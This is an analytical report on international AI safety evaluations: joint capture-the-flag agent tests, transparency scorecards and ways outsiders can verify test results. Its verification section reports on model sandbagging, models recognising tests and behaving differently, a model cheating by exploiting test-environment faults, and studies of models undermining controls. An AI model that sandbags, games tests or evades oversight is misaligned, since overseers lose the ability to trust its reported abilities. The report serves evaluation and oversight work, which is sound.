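In the British-led strand, agents tried to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, which involve finding hidden text by exploiting a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Institutes from the United Kingdom, Australia and the European Union ran two open-weight models on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results.

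The agents' success rates depended most on the choice of benchmark. Model E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F averaged 56.5% and 8.2%. Neither the wording of the instructions nor the removal of a single tool had a clear effect on success. An agent that lost its Python tool ran Python from the command line instead, although on Intercode this multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F.

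Doubling the token limit barely helped. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it kept repeating itself. Model F was more likely to give up. Seah and colleagues advise testers to try several limits beforehand and set the final one above the point where extra tokens stop helping. That point will probably be higher for stronger models, so 2.5 million tokens should not become the standard limit.

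Repeated attempts were more informative. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, solving each on some attempts and failing on others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. A single attempt at each puzzle would therefore have been an unreliable measure of either agent's ability. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts but changed little after that, which suggests that similar tests should use at least five.

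Many failures had little to do with the agents' skill. In about half of the Intercode runs examined, the agent needed a file that was missing or unreadable. Nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest puzzles involved failed attempts to reach the internet, so some may have been hard mainly because the test environment was faulty. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but the scores probably understate their ability.

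The write-up's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both report one result the wrong way round. In the statistical analysis, Model E got worse as the testers raised the temperature, the setting for randomness, while Model F was largely unaffected. Most of the detailed evidence is about Model E's decline, so someone probably swapped the labels. Readers who saw only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models, even though institutes from several countries had worked on the analysis.

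### Who controlled the tests?

UK AISI called the July 2025 exercise the largest the Network had run. It also seems to be the most recent, as Adan and colleagues found no later ones when they searched in October 2026. They examined 29 records of what each member had done in the three exercises, with ten members in each of the first two and nine in the third.

Their analysis distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It covers both setting the framework, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and supplying content, such as tasks and translations, for a framework someone else has set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access a test needs. An evaluator can have one without the other. For example, African researchers in the Masakhane community designed a benchmark called Uhura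 but ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could have ended the credits, and the researchers could see only what the models wrote.

The table shows the main role that Adan and colleagues recorded for each member in the two 2025 exercises. Institutes that "added to the design" did not lead but contributed something new, such as tasks, metrics or variations on the test.

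| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore and United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Led and ran models | Language work and analysis |
| Australia | Added to the design and ran models | Added to the design and ran models |
| France | Added to the design | Added to the design and ran models |
| South Korea | Language work and analysis | Added to the design and ran models |
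| EU AI Office | Input on analysis | Ran models |
| United States | Input on analysis | Did not take part |
| Kenya | Language work and analysis | Added to the design |
| Canada | Language work and analysis | Language work and analysis |

Including the 2024 pilot, institutes led in eight cases and ran models in all of them. They also ran models in five of the other 14 cases with a recorded role. Kenya's part in the design grew between the two 2025 exercises. In February it assessed responses in Kiswahili, and in July it also wrote ten new tasks, with tools, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. France, South Korea and Australia also contributed to the July design without leading, and all three ran models.

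Canada has no recorded model runs either, so it is hard to attribute Kenya's position to poverty alone. Adan and colleagues conclude that it has more to do with how the Network organises joint tests. They call Kenya's role "extractive collaboration", meaning that it contributes to an evaluation while others control the framework and infrastructure. The label seems harsh, since the Kenyan institute's staff are named co-authors and its tasks brought Kenyan concerns into the test, and especially since Canada did much the same work.

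They also point out that the judges did worst in languages whose annotators had little control over the tests, but two cases weaken this pattern. Singapore, which had the most control, annotated the Hindi results. In February, the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise. A shortage of training data more likely explains the failures in Telugu and Kiswahili. Control still matters because an institute that notices a bad judge may have no power to replace it.

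### What the documents cannot show

Public reports cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to interview participants. They treat a missing record as unknown rather than as proof that an institute did nothing. Seven of the 29 records are blank because the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leaders.

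Official accounts differ on who led the July exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader, along with Singapore and the United Kingdom. UK AISI names only Singapore and the United Kingdom as leaders of the two strands, and Adan and colleagues code Japan as a contributor with no recorded model runs. If the Australian account is right, Japan is an exception to the rule that leaders ran the models, but the position of Kenya and Canada is unchanged.

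### The case for dividing the work

Having one institute run the models made scores in different languages easier to compare. If each country had tested its own language on its own computers, nobody could have told whether a low score in Telugu came from the language or from Canada's set-up. Dividing the work also gave each institute results in nine or ten languages, though it translated and annotated only one to three. Kenya did not have to build a testing platform before contributing its knowledge of mobile-money fraud, which Singapore lacked.

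The drawback is that one operator's mistake can affect every language. In the pilot, two other institutes exposed Singapore's scoring error by running the same maths test. Japan and Australia provided a similar check in February 2025 by independently testing the models in Japanese and Mandarin. The Singapore-led strand in July had less protection against such mistakes. France and South Korea ran their own tests, but they changed the model, the judge's instructions or the settings, so their tests did not exactly repeat Singapore's.

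It also matters whether a partner can repeat a test. Singapore put the February datasets in a public software repository, and both models were open-weight, so Kenya or Canada could rerun that exercise with suitable hardware. They would need help to repeat the July test of the larger agent, because it was a closed model and the report does not name it.

Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the exercise. Direct access seems more urgent than shared leadership, since an exercise with nine leaders could lose the consistency that made it useful. Singapore could keep running the main tests while each partner repeated a few dozen tasks in its own language, which should be enough to catch a gross error. Kenya would need some outside support even for that because, on the public record, its institute has a permanent team and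 a mandate of several years but no computing power of its own.

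## Do transparency scorecards make developers in different countries comparable?

Kenya's institute lacks the computing power to repeat a test of an AI agent, but its staff can read what developers publish. Transparency scorecards and common questionnaires are meant to make those publications comparable. They have led some companies to disclose more, but they are less useful for comparing developers across borders, largely because a company's score depends heavily on whether it agreed to take part.

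### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Since 2023, researchers from several American universities have scored the companies behind foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) on transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. Each company can earn one point on each of 100 yes-or-no indicators about its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles incidents.

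The team asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions, and seven did. The team chose six more companies because of their importance and wrote their reports itself, using what it could find of the information they had made public. Two team members then independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion.

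Each company then saw its provisional scores and had a week to start disputing them. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 19 points.

For example, the first indicator in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that houses the index, covers how the developer acquired its data. To earn the point, a company has to say which methods it used: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from its own products, licensed data, new data made by people, data generated by models, or something else.

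DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did not submit a report, so the team looked for information about its training data in the supplement to a journal article and on the company's website. According to these sources, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1 was trained on web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek also licensed some data. But the team could not tell whether the e-books came from an existing dataset or from DeepSeek's own crawling, or exactly what data DeepSeek used to turn the base model into R1. The team gave DeepSeek no point, just as it would have if the company had published nothing.

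Other decisions were just as close. DeepSeek's passage about filtering out personal information, hate speech and spam earned two points, for describing the filtering methods and their purpose, but not a third, for explaining how the company carried out the filtering. Reasonable scorers could disagree, but the team publishes the evidence and its reasons, so anyone can challenge the result.

### The scores of December 2025

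The 13 companies averaged 40.7 points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney received scores for the first time. The table shows the total scores alongside Stanford CRFM (2025)'s list of who wrote each report. The last column adds up the scores for the five indicators on risks and the five on mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce those risks.

| Company | Headquarters | Report written by | Total score | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 |
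|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | United States | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Index team | 46 | 7 |
| Google | United States | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | United States | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | United States | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | China | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | United States | Company | 31 | 1 |
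| Alibaba | China | Index team | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | France | Index team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | United States | Index team | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | United States | Index team | 14 | 0 |

The nine American companies averaged 43 points and the other four 35.5. The two Chinese companies among them averaged 29. These scores are weak evidence that American developers are more open. Without IBM, the American average drops to 36.5. Even with IBM included, the 7.5-point gap between American and other companies is smaller than the 9.7 points that companies gained on average by responding to their provisional scores.

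Who wrote the report makes a much bigger difference. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Six of the nine American companies wrote their own, but only one of the four elsewhere did. Separating the two groups removes the American advantage:

| Report written by | Average, American companies | Average, companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
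| Company | 52 (six companies) | 66 (AI21 Labs only) |
| Index team | 25 (three companies) | 25 (three companies) |

These groups are far too small to rule out a difference by nationality, but comparing American and Chinese developers by their total scores would mostly measure which companies had filled in the form.

Companies that wrote their own reports did better, likely for two reasons. First, they could reveal things the team had no way of finding, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Second, searches miss some information that is already public. The team used an AI agent alongside its human searchers, and for the average company the agent found information the humans had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. There was probably more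 that neither found.

Alternatively, secretive companies may be less willing to take part. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model's weights or a log of changes. Participating companies earned an average of 4.6 of these points, and the others earned about a quarter fewer, at 3.5. But the nonparticipating companies' total scores were less than half those of the participants. Secrecy therefore probably explains part of the difference in total scores, but not most of it.

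Chinese companies may face further disadvantages. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that English-language searches could have missed relevant documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching. They also suggest that some indicators are based on Western arrangements, and that Chinese companies may work with their government in ways the index does not capture. No Chinese company wrote its own report, because Zhipu AI did not reply to the team's invitation and Baidu and 01.AI declined.

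Everyone on the index team is based in the United States, and the Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores, and nothing in the published method suggests otherwise. Still, adding some scorers from other countries would be an easy way to make the index more credible abroad.

### How much did transparency fall?

The average score in 2024 was 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports a fall to 40 but notes that the criteria had changed. Transparency probably did decline, but the change in criteria makes the size of the fall misleading.

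The team scored 14 companies in 2024, and nine of them returned in 2025. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four each lost fewer than ten. The nine fell by an average of five or six points, about a third of the headline figure. The rest of the fall came from the change in which companies were scored, since the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

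Even the smaller fall is between scores measured in different ways. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, however generally, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Mistral's flagship also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, so the company's 37-point loss reflects a different kind of product as well as less disclosure.

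Some companies did become less open. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training dataset, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

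The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) later published the same round of scoring in a journal. The EU now requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the team matched its 2025 indicators to the EU's template. A new edition would therefore help show whether the law has made companies more open about their data.

According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI conducted a narrower review of how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. Two authors read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports and assessed four practices, including whether providers share information on usage and report incidents. With so few practices, a reader can see exactly what a company has failed to publish, which a total out of 100 hides.

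### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima framework is less ambitious, because the OECD publishes organisations' answers without scoring them. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Washington think tank Brookings, examined the first round of reports. It also drew on a survey of 110 people and interviews with others who had designed the framework or worked in the field.

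The first version, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections:

- finding and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and information security;
- publishing information about advanced AI systems;
- internal governance and handling of incidents;
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
- research on safety and on risks to society;
- advancing human and global interests.

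By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese and seven American, while Canada and Germany had two apiece. The other four came from South Korea, Israel, Denmark and Romania. No companies from the other three G7 members, Britain, France and Italy, had reported. Only organisations based in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's AI principles, can report. That seems to exclude companies based in China.

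The questions were open-ended and there was no page limit. Bogen and colleagues conclude that this flexibility helped very different organisations take part, from large developers of foundation models to firms with fewer than ten employees. Some participants also benefited because answering the questions made their departments coordinate.

But the same flexibility made the answers hard to compare. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, who use AI in products or services. Several marked multiple questions "not applicable". A Canadian official comparing how two companies test for dangerous capabilities might therefore find that one report describes tests of a particular model and the other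 describes general company policy.

Scoring the reports would put pressure on organisations to give fuller answers, but it could also discourage them from taking part. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and suggested a system for ranking or scoring reports. Bogen and colleagues note that the idea met with objections. The transparency index, which scores companies, illustrates the risk to participation, since most of the companies contacted for it in 2025 did not submit a report. The OECD has so far chosen wider participation, which makes sense for a voluntary framework less than two years old.

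Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, addresses part of the problem. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to them. Its simpler, more structured format should help small companies, and its questions now take account of AI agents. Organisations can also refer to tools listed in an OECD catalogue, which should make it clearer which tools they use.

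Separating the roles should help most with comparisons across borders, because readers can compare one model developer's answers with another's. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use the new version. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but also the Paris transport operator RATP, the online retailer Zalando and a preparatory school. Comparing the school's answers with OpenAI's would make little sense. Even two model developers may answer in different detail, and both can leave out embarrassing information.

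The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be part of its next analytical review to submit reports by 1 September 2026. The number of reports will matter less than whether developers in the same role answered the same questions in enough detail to compare. The review should also be able to show how many of the organisations that made pledges kept them.

### Scoring countries

Governments can be scored too. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, the Beijing-based World Internet Conference assesses how prepared 24 countries are to deal with risks from advanced AI. The project's co-leads came from Renmin University of China, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge, and the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, as well as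 the British Standards Institution and the European nonprofit SaferAI.

The assessment has 22 indicators grouped into six dimensions. Researchers answered 130 detailed yes-or-no questions using public documents, with a cut-off date of 31 August 2026. They then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest).

The indicator on adversarial testing and safety evaluation, for example, depends on four facts:

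1. Institutions in the country have published results of red-teaming for specific models or systems.
2. The country has arrangements for assessing safety before deployment.
3. Its institutions have published evaluations of whole systems or agents.
4. It has official guidance on how to do such tests.

A country with the first three is in tier S. Tier A requires either the first and third or the last three together. Tier B requires the first alone, or the second with either the third or the fourth. Tier C requires any one of the last three, and a country with none of the four is in tier D.

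Fixed rules like these are easier to check than a panel's overall impression. However, a country's tier doesn't depend on what the tests found, so a country could reach tier S with published results showing that its models readily help with weapons. The rules also count publications by companies, so one laboratory's report can count toward an entire country's tier.

Missing evidence counts as "no", but the World Internet Conference warns that this does not prove an arrangement is absent, and that countries differ in how much they publish. The 13 high-income countries were better prepared overall than the 11 others, though some of this difference may be because they have more documents online.

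The assessment is more useful for finding common weaknesses. About two-thirds of the countries reached tier S or A for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 40% did on the testing indicator described above, and only around a quarter did for reporting incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference sensibly does not combine the tiers into country scores or a ranking, which would lead governments to argue about their position instead of the gaps they share. The method does not obviously favour China. One of the 130 questions is about membership of specialist safety bodies, and the researchers answered it using the membership list of the international network of AI institutes, to which China does not belong. The sample omits Kenya, which does belong.

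### Do high scores reward safety or paperwork?

A developer can publish a great deal about a dangerous model. In the 2025 transparency index, a company could fail all ten indicators on risks and mitigations and still score 90. The AI company Writer scored more than twice as high as OpenAI overall, but it earned four of the ten points for risks and mitigations, while OpenAI earned seven. The totals would have misled an official concerned about dangerous capabilities.

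Even the risk indicators measure whether developers report their results, not how safe those results are. IBM published its model's scores on several kinds of harm, including 0.81 for leaking personal information, where a higher score is safer, but publishing a score of 0.31 would also have met the requirement.

Companies can also earn points by explaining that they lack the information. Wan and colleagues found that no company had published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Yet Writer, which sells to other businesses, received full marks for transparency about usage after explaining that it does not have this information. It is fair not to punish a company for something it cannot know, but an official who saw full marks would expect to find usage figures.

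Low scores are ambiguous too. Google told the team that publishing its computing figures, alongside details of the model's design and training data, could expose trade secrets and help people reverse-engineer the model. That is a plausible reason to withhold those figures, but it hardly justifies silence on every topic. IBM, which earned all 34 points for inputs, put its model's total cost at about $10 million. The models thought to have used the most computing power in training came from the companies that disclosed the least about it. These are often the models that worry governments most, and a scorecard tends to provide the least information about them.

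The best reply to the paperwork objection is that the index has led companies to publish information that was not public before. In 2024, they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha each earned roughly half of their points from new disclosures. Several companies disclosed for the first time the hardware and amount of computation used to train their flagship models.

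Some of this information bears directly on safety. Major developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that made such commitments. It found that 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were protecting their weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement precisely, but a government worried about stolen models could learn something from these descriptions.

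Other gains were modest or temporary. Some of the new information in 2024 was companies' statements that they had not used human labour to create training data. AI21 Labs published its computing use, energy use and carbon emissions that year, but none of these figures for its next flagship model. The scorers can judge whether a company's answer is specific enough, but they cannot inspect its records to check whether the answer is true.

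A government comparing two developers is therefore better served by their answers to the questions that bear on its decision than by their total scores on the index. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at the time. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a foreign official could not tell how much of any published benchmark score was due to that overlap.

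## How can an outsider tell that a test result is genuine?

The researchers behind the transparency index cannot inspect a company's records, and a government that receives a foreign test result is usually in the same position. It should treat the result as good evidence only if five things are true:

- The model that the testers examined is the one people use.
- The testers made a serious effort to draw out its abilities.
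- The model had not seen the questions in training.
- The model did not behave differently because it recognised a test.
- The report includes the unfavourable results.

A tester can get any of these wrong by mistake, and a dishonest developer can exploit all of them. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries. Some checks have improved since then, but most still need the developer's cooperation.

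### Was it the right model?

Developers often change a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it, so the published result may describe a version that was never released. A company that wanted to mislead could also submit a weaker model, or keep a stronger one for itself.

This is easy to check for an open-weight model. The tester publishes a hash of the model's files, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in them changes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

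An institute can check a closed model's result by repeating part of the test through the developer's public online service and comparing the scores. Any institute can do this today, but only after the model is released, and an honest difference in prompts or settings can make it look as if the developer substituted another model. Repeating the test also cannot detect a stronger model that the company has never released. For that, Scher and Thiergart suggest using intelligence agencies, which might infer from a country's economic or military activity that it has more capable systems. They concede that this could fail if the country used those systems for AI research or hacking, which are probably the uses that would worry a rival most.

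### Did the testers try hard enough?

A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time or that the model refused to answer. The developer or the model may also lower the score on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Better access makes these explanations easier to tell apart. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the American nonprofit METR the final model to test, along with a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. With both versions, a tester can see whether a model that refuses a request could have fulfilled it. METR (2026) reports that it could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

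Nobody can rule out that a more skilled tester would have got a higher score. Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient elicitation, meaning proof that the testers drew out enough of a model's abilities, among the tools that verification would need, but they think such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI. A foreign official can check that the testers made an effort, but should treat the score as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

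### Had the model seen the questions?

Contamination means that test questions are in a model's training data. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's federal industry department (ISED) in July 2026, the country's AI institute warns that developers have difficulty keeping any public information out of training data. Some test authors add "canary strings", distinctive text that helps others detect whether a model has trained on the test file. Canary strings do not help if a developer trains on similar questions generated from the published ones.

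The Canadian institute therefore recommends withholding part of every test. Suppose an institute randomly divides 600 questions, publishes 400 and keeps 200 secret. A model that has not trained on the published questions should do about equally well on both sets. If it gets 85% of the published questions right and 72% of the secret ones, the 13-point gap is 3.6 times its standard error, so contamination is a likely explanation. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Testers disagree about how much to withhold, but ISED thinks only a large share would reduce the risk substantially.

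MLCommons and Scale AI already use hidden test sets, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an American government programme that tests models on "blind" datasets. However, a closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer receives every question the tester sends. Unless a contract or technical barrier prevents the developer from keeping the questions, the test may no longer be secret after its first use.

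### Did the model recognise the test?

Apollo Research, which looks for models covertly working against their developers, has worked with OpenAI to study models' ability to recognise tests. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), this joint work showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but a model may still recognise a test without giving any sign of it. Observing the model during real work is a better check. Apollo Research is now examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine controls during the company's internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. A foreign institute could hardly do the same, because the records of that work contain many company secrets.

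A model can also cheat on the test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, such as exploiting faults in the test environment. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and about 63% if the tester drops those 20 tasks. Readers need to know which rule the tester used and how many cases of cheating it found.

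### Is anything missing from the report?

If a developer commissions four independent tests and its model has a 50% chance of passing each one, the developer has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass. It could then publish only a passing result, in a report that contains no false statements.

Pre-registration, which the institutes discussed after their 2024 pilot, is the usual remedy. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, also requires evaluators to document and justify any departure from the registered plan. Pre-registration only helps if outsiders can see that the plan exists. An institute with a secret test could publish the plan's hash in advance and later show the plan itself to a partner, who could confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

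### Inspectors, secured hardware and cryptographic proof

These checks may be enough between allies, but rivals need verification, which is the main subject of Scher and Thiergart's survey. The developer would still have to take part in verification.

The simplest method is to send inspectors to watch the developer's researchers run the tests. Inspectors can respond to what they see, for example by asking for a further experiment. But they may learn secrets, and they can struggle to confirm that the right model is being tested.

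Another method is to repeat a random sample of the work. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 answers and an inspector secretly chooses 20 to regenerate from the same model. The inspector has about an 88% chance of catching at least one falsified answer if the developer falsified 10% of them, but about 18% if it falsified 1%. The inspector has to allow for small random differences between honest runs. If the developer and inspector were from rival countries, they would need to run the check in a data centre that both trusted not to leak the model.

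Secured hardware could reduce the need for such trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs approved code and keeps the data inside hidden, even from the computer's owner. A test would go roughly as follows:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the test program.
2. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, and neither can read what the other has loaded.
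3. The hardware runs the test, computes a hash of the model and the code, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip.
4. When the developer deploys the model, the hardware signs a new hash, and an inspector checks that the two match.

Scher and Thiergart considered this "mostly solved in principle" in 2024, but estimated that it would be ready in one to four years. At the time, the relevant feature of NVIDIA's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, while leading models need many. Newer chips may remove that limit. Protecting a chip from a government that holds it and can take it apart is harder, and anyone who extracted the secret key could sign a false result.

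Cryptographers have also designed proofs that do not require trusting a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, similar to a hash, and then proves mathematically that this model produced a given answer, without revealing the model. Generating such a proof has required far more computing power than generating the answer, so for large models these proofs are more plausible for spot checks than for certifying a whole evaluation.

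| Mechanism | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | The score does not come from memorised questions | In use |
| Repeat test through a public service | The released model performs like the tested one | In use, but only after release |
| Evaluators on site | The testers saw the model and how the company handles it | Pilots arranged by companies; a design for rival governments |
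| Re-running a sample of answers | The reported answers came from the declared model | Feasible with access to the model; rivals lack a shared data centre |
| Test inside secured hardware | The approved test ran without exposing either side's secrets | The parts exist, but may not withstand a state |
| Signed hash | The tested and deployed models are identical | A design for international use |
| Tamper-proof record of changes | The released model differs only slightly from the tested one | A design, with precedents in ordinary software |
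| Mathematical proof of an answer | A particular model produced a particular answer | Research, too costly for routine tests of large models |

Even perfect versions of these tools would prove only that a certain test ran on a certain model, not that the test was any good. Serious evaluations may also require testers to retrain the model or examine its internal workings, which is hard to specify in advance as approved code. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors in a well-guarded data centre may be more practical in such cases.

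### Openness and secrecy

Publishing more about an evaluation helps others find mistakes, but it also makes it easier for developers to train on the test and for criminals to learn from it. ISED makes openness the default and recommends that evaluators disclose at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. They should consider withholding dangerous datasets, details of successful attacks, and questions that could end up in training data.

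The Canadian institute resolves much of the tension by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, such as how the authors built and validated a secret dataset, perhaps with some artificial examples. Trusted bodies, including the Network's members, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

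This is sensible, but it helps least when governments don't trust each other. Kenya, a Network member, could ask to see how testers broke a model's safeguards, while China would get only the public summary. ISED also leaves evaluators to decide case by case who counts as trustworthy. An institute could at least publish a list of what it withheld and why, so that excluded governments would know what they had not seen.

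Governments have their own reasons to withhold information. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the Network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. Both countries have leading AI companies, and an institute that passed a company's secrets to nine foreign partners might not get early access to that company's next model. Sharing a test for weapons knowledge could also reveal what the institute's own government knows.

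Developers mainly cite security and competition. Evaluators are a natural target for thieves because they may hold sensitive material from several companies but have smaller security teams. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

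Some of the industry's caution is harder to justify. In its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, endorses outside assessments "in appropriate contexts" as a complement to internal ones. That leaves the companies to decide which contexts are appropriate. OpenAI also required its communications and legal staff to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. Lawyers and engineers can identify trade secrets without help from communications staff, whose job is to protect the company's reputation.

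### Who counts as independent?

Readers who cannot check a result have to rely on the evaluator, so the evaluator's ties to the developer matter. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist intended to set minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce, an American nonprofit, says in *Governance* that it founded and chairs the Forum.

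The standard bars developers from having organisational or financial control over their evaluators. Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including any stake a competitor of the developer holds in them. They must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these rules have large gaps. The checklist covers current jobs but not recent ones, past consulting or pending offers, whereas the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman draws this example from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. Other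 evaluators may not disclose such talks voluntarily, and the Forum could close this gap by adding one question.

The treatment of competitors matters especially across borders. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, an official whose country's leading company had just failed a test would want to know whether a foreign competitor owned part of the tester.

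In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also objects that many of the Forum's twelve members depend on the same circle of donors and recruit from the companies they assess. This is a weakness, but banning former employees would exclude many of the people who understand these models. Cooling-off periods seem a better answer, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among the protocols for its assessors.

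The Forum asked for more in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Several heads of AI companies had just called for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company. The letter's signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want those evaluators to have:

- full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no payment that depends on their findings;
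- colleagues from several organisations, with freedom to publish their disagreements;
- the right to publish findings and evidence, after a time-limited process in which companies can redact only certain kinds of sensitive information;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

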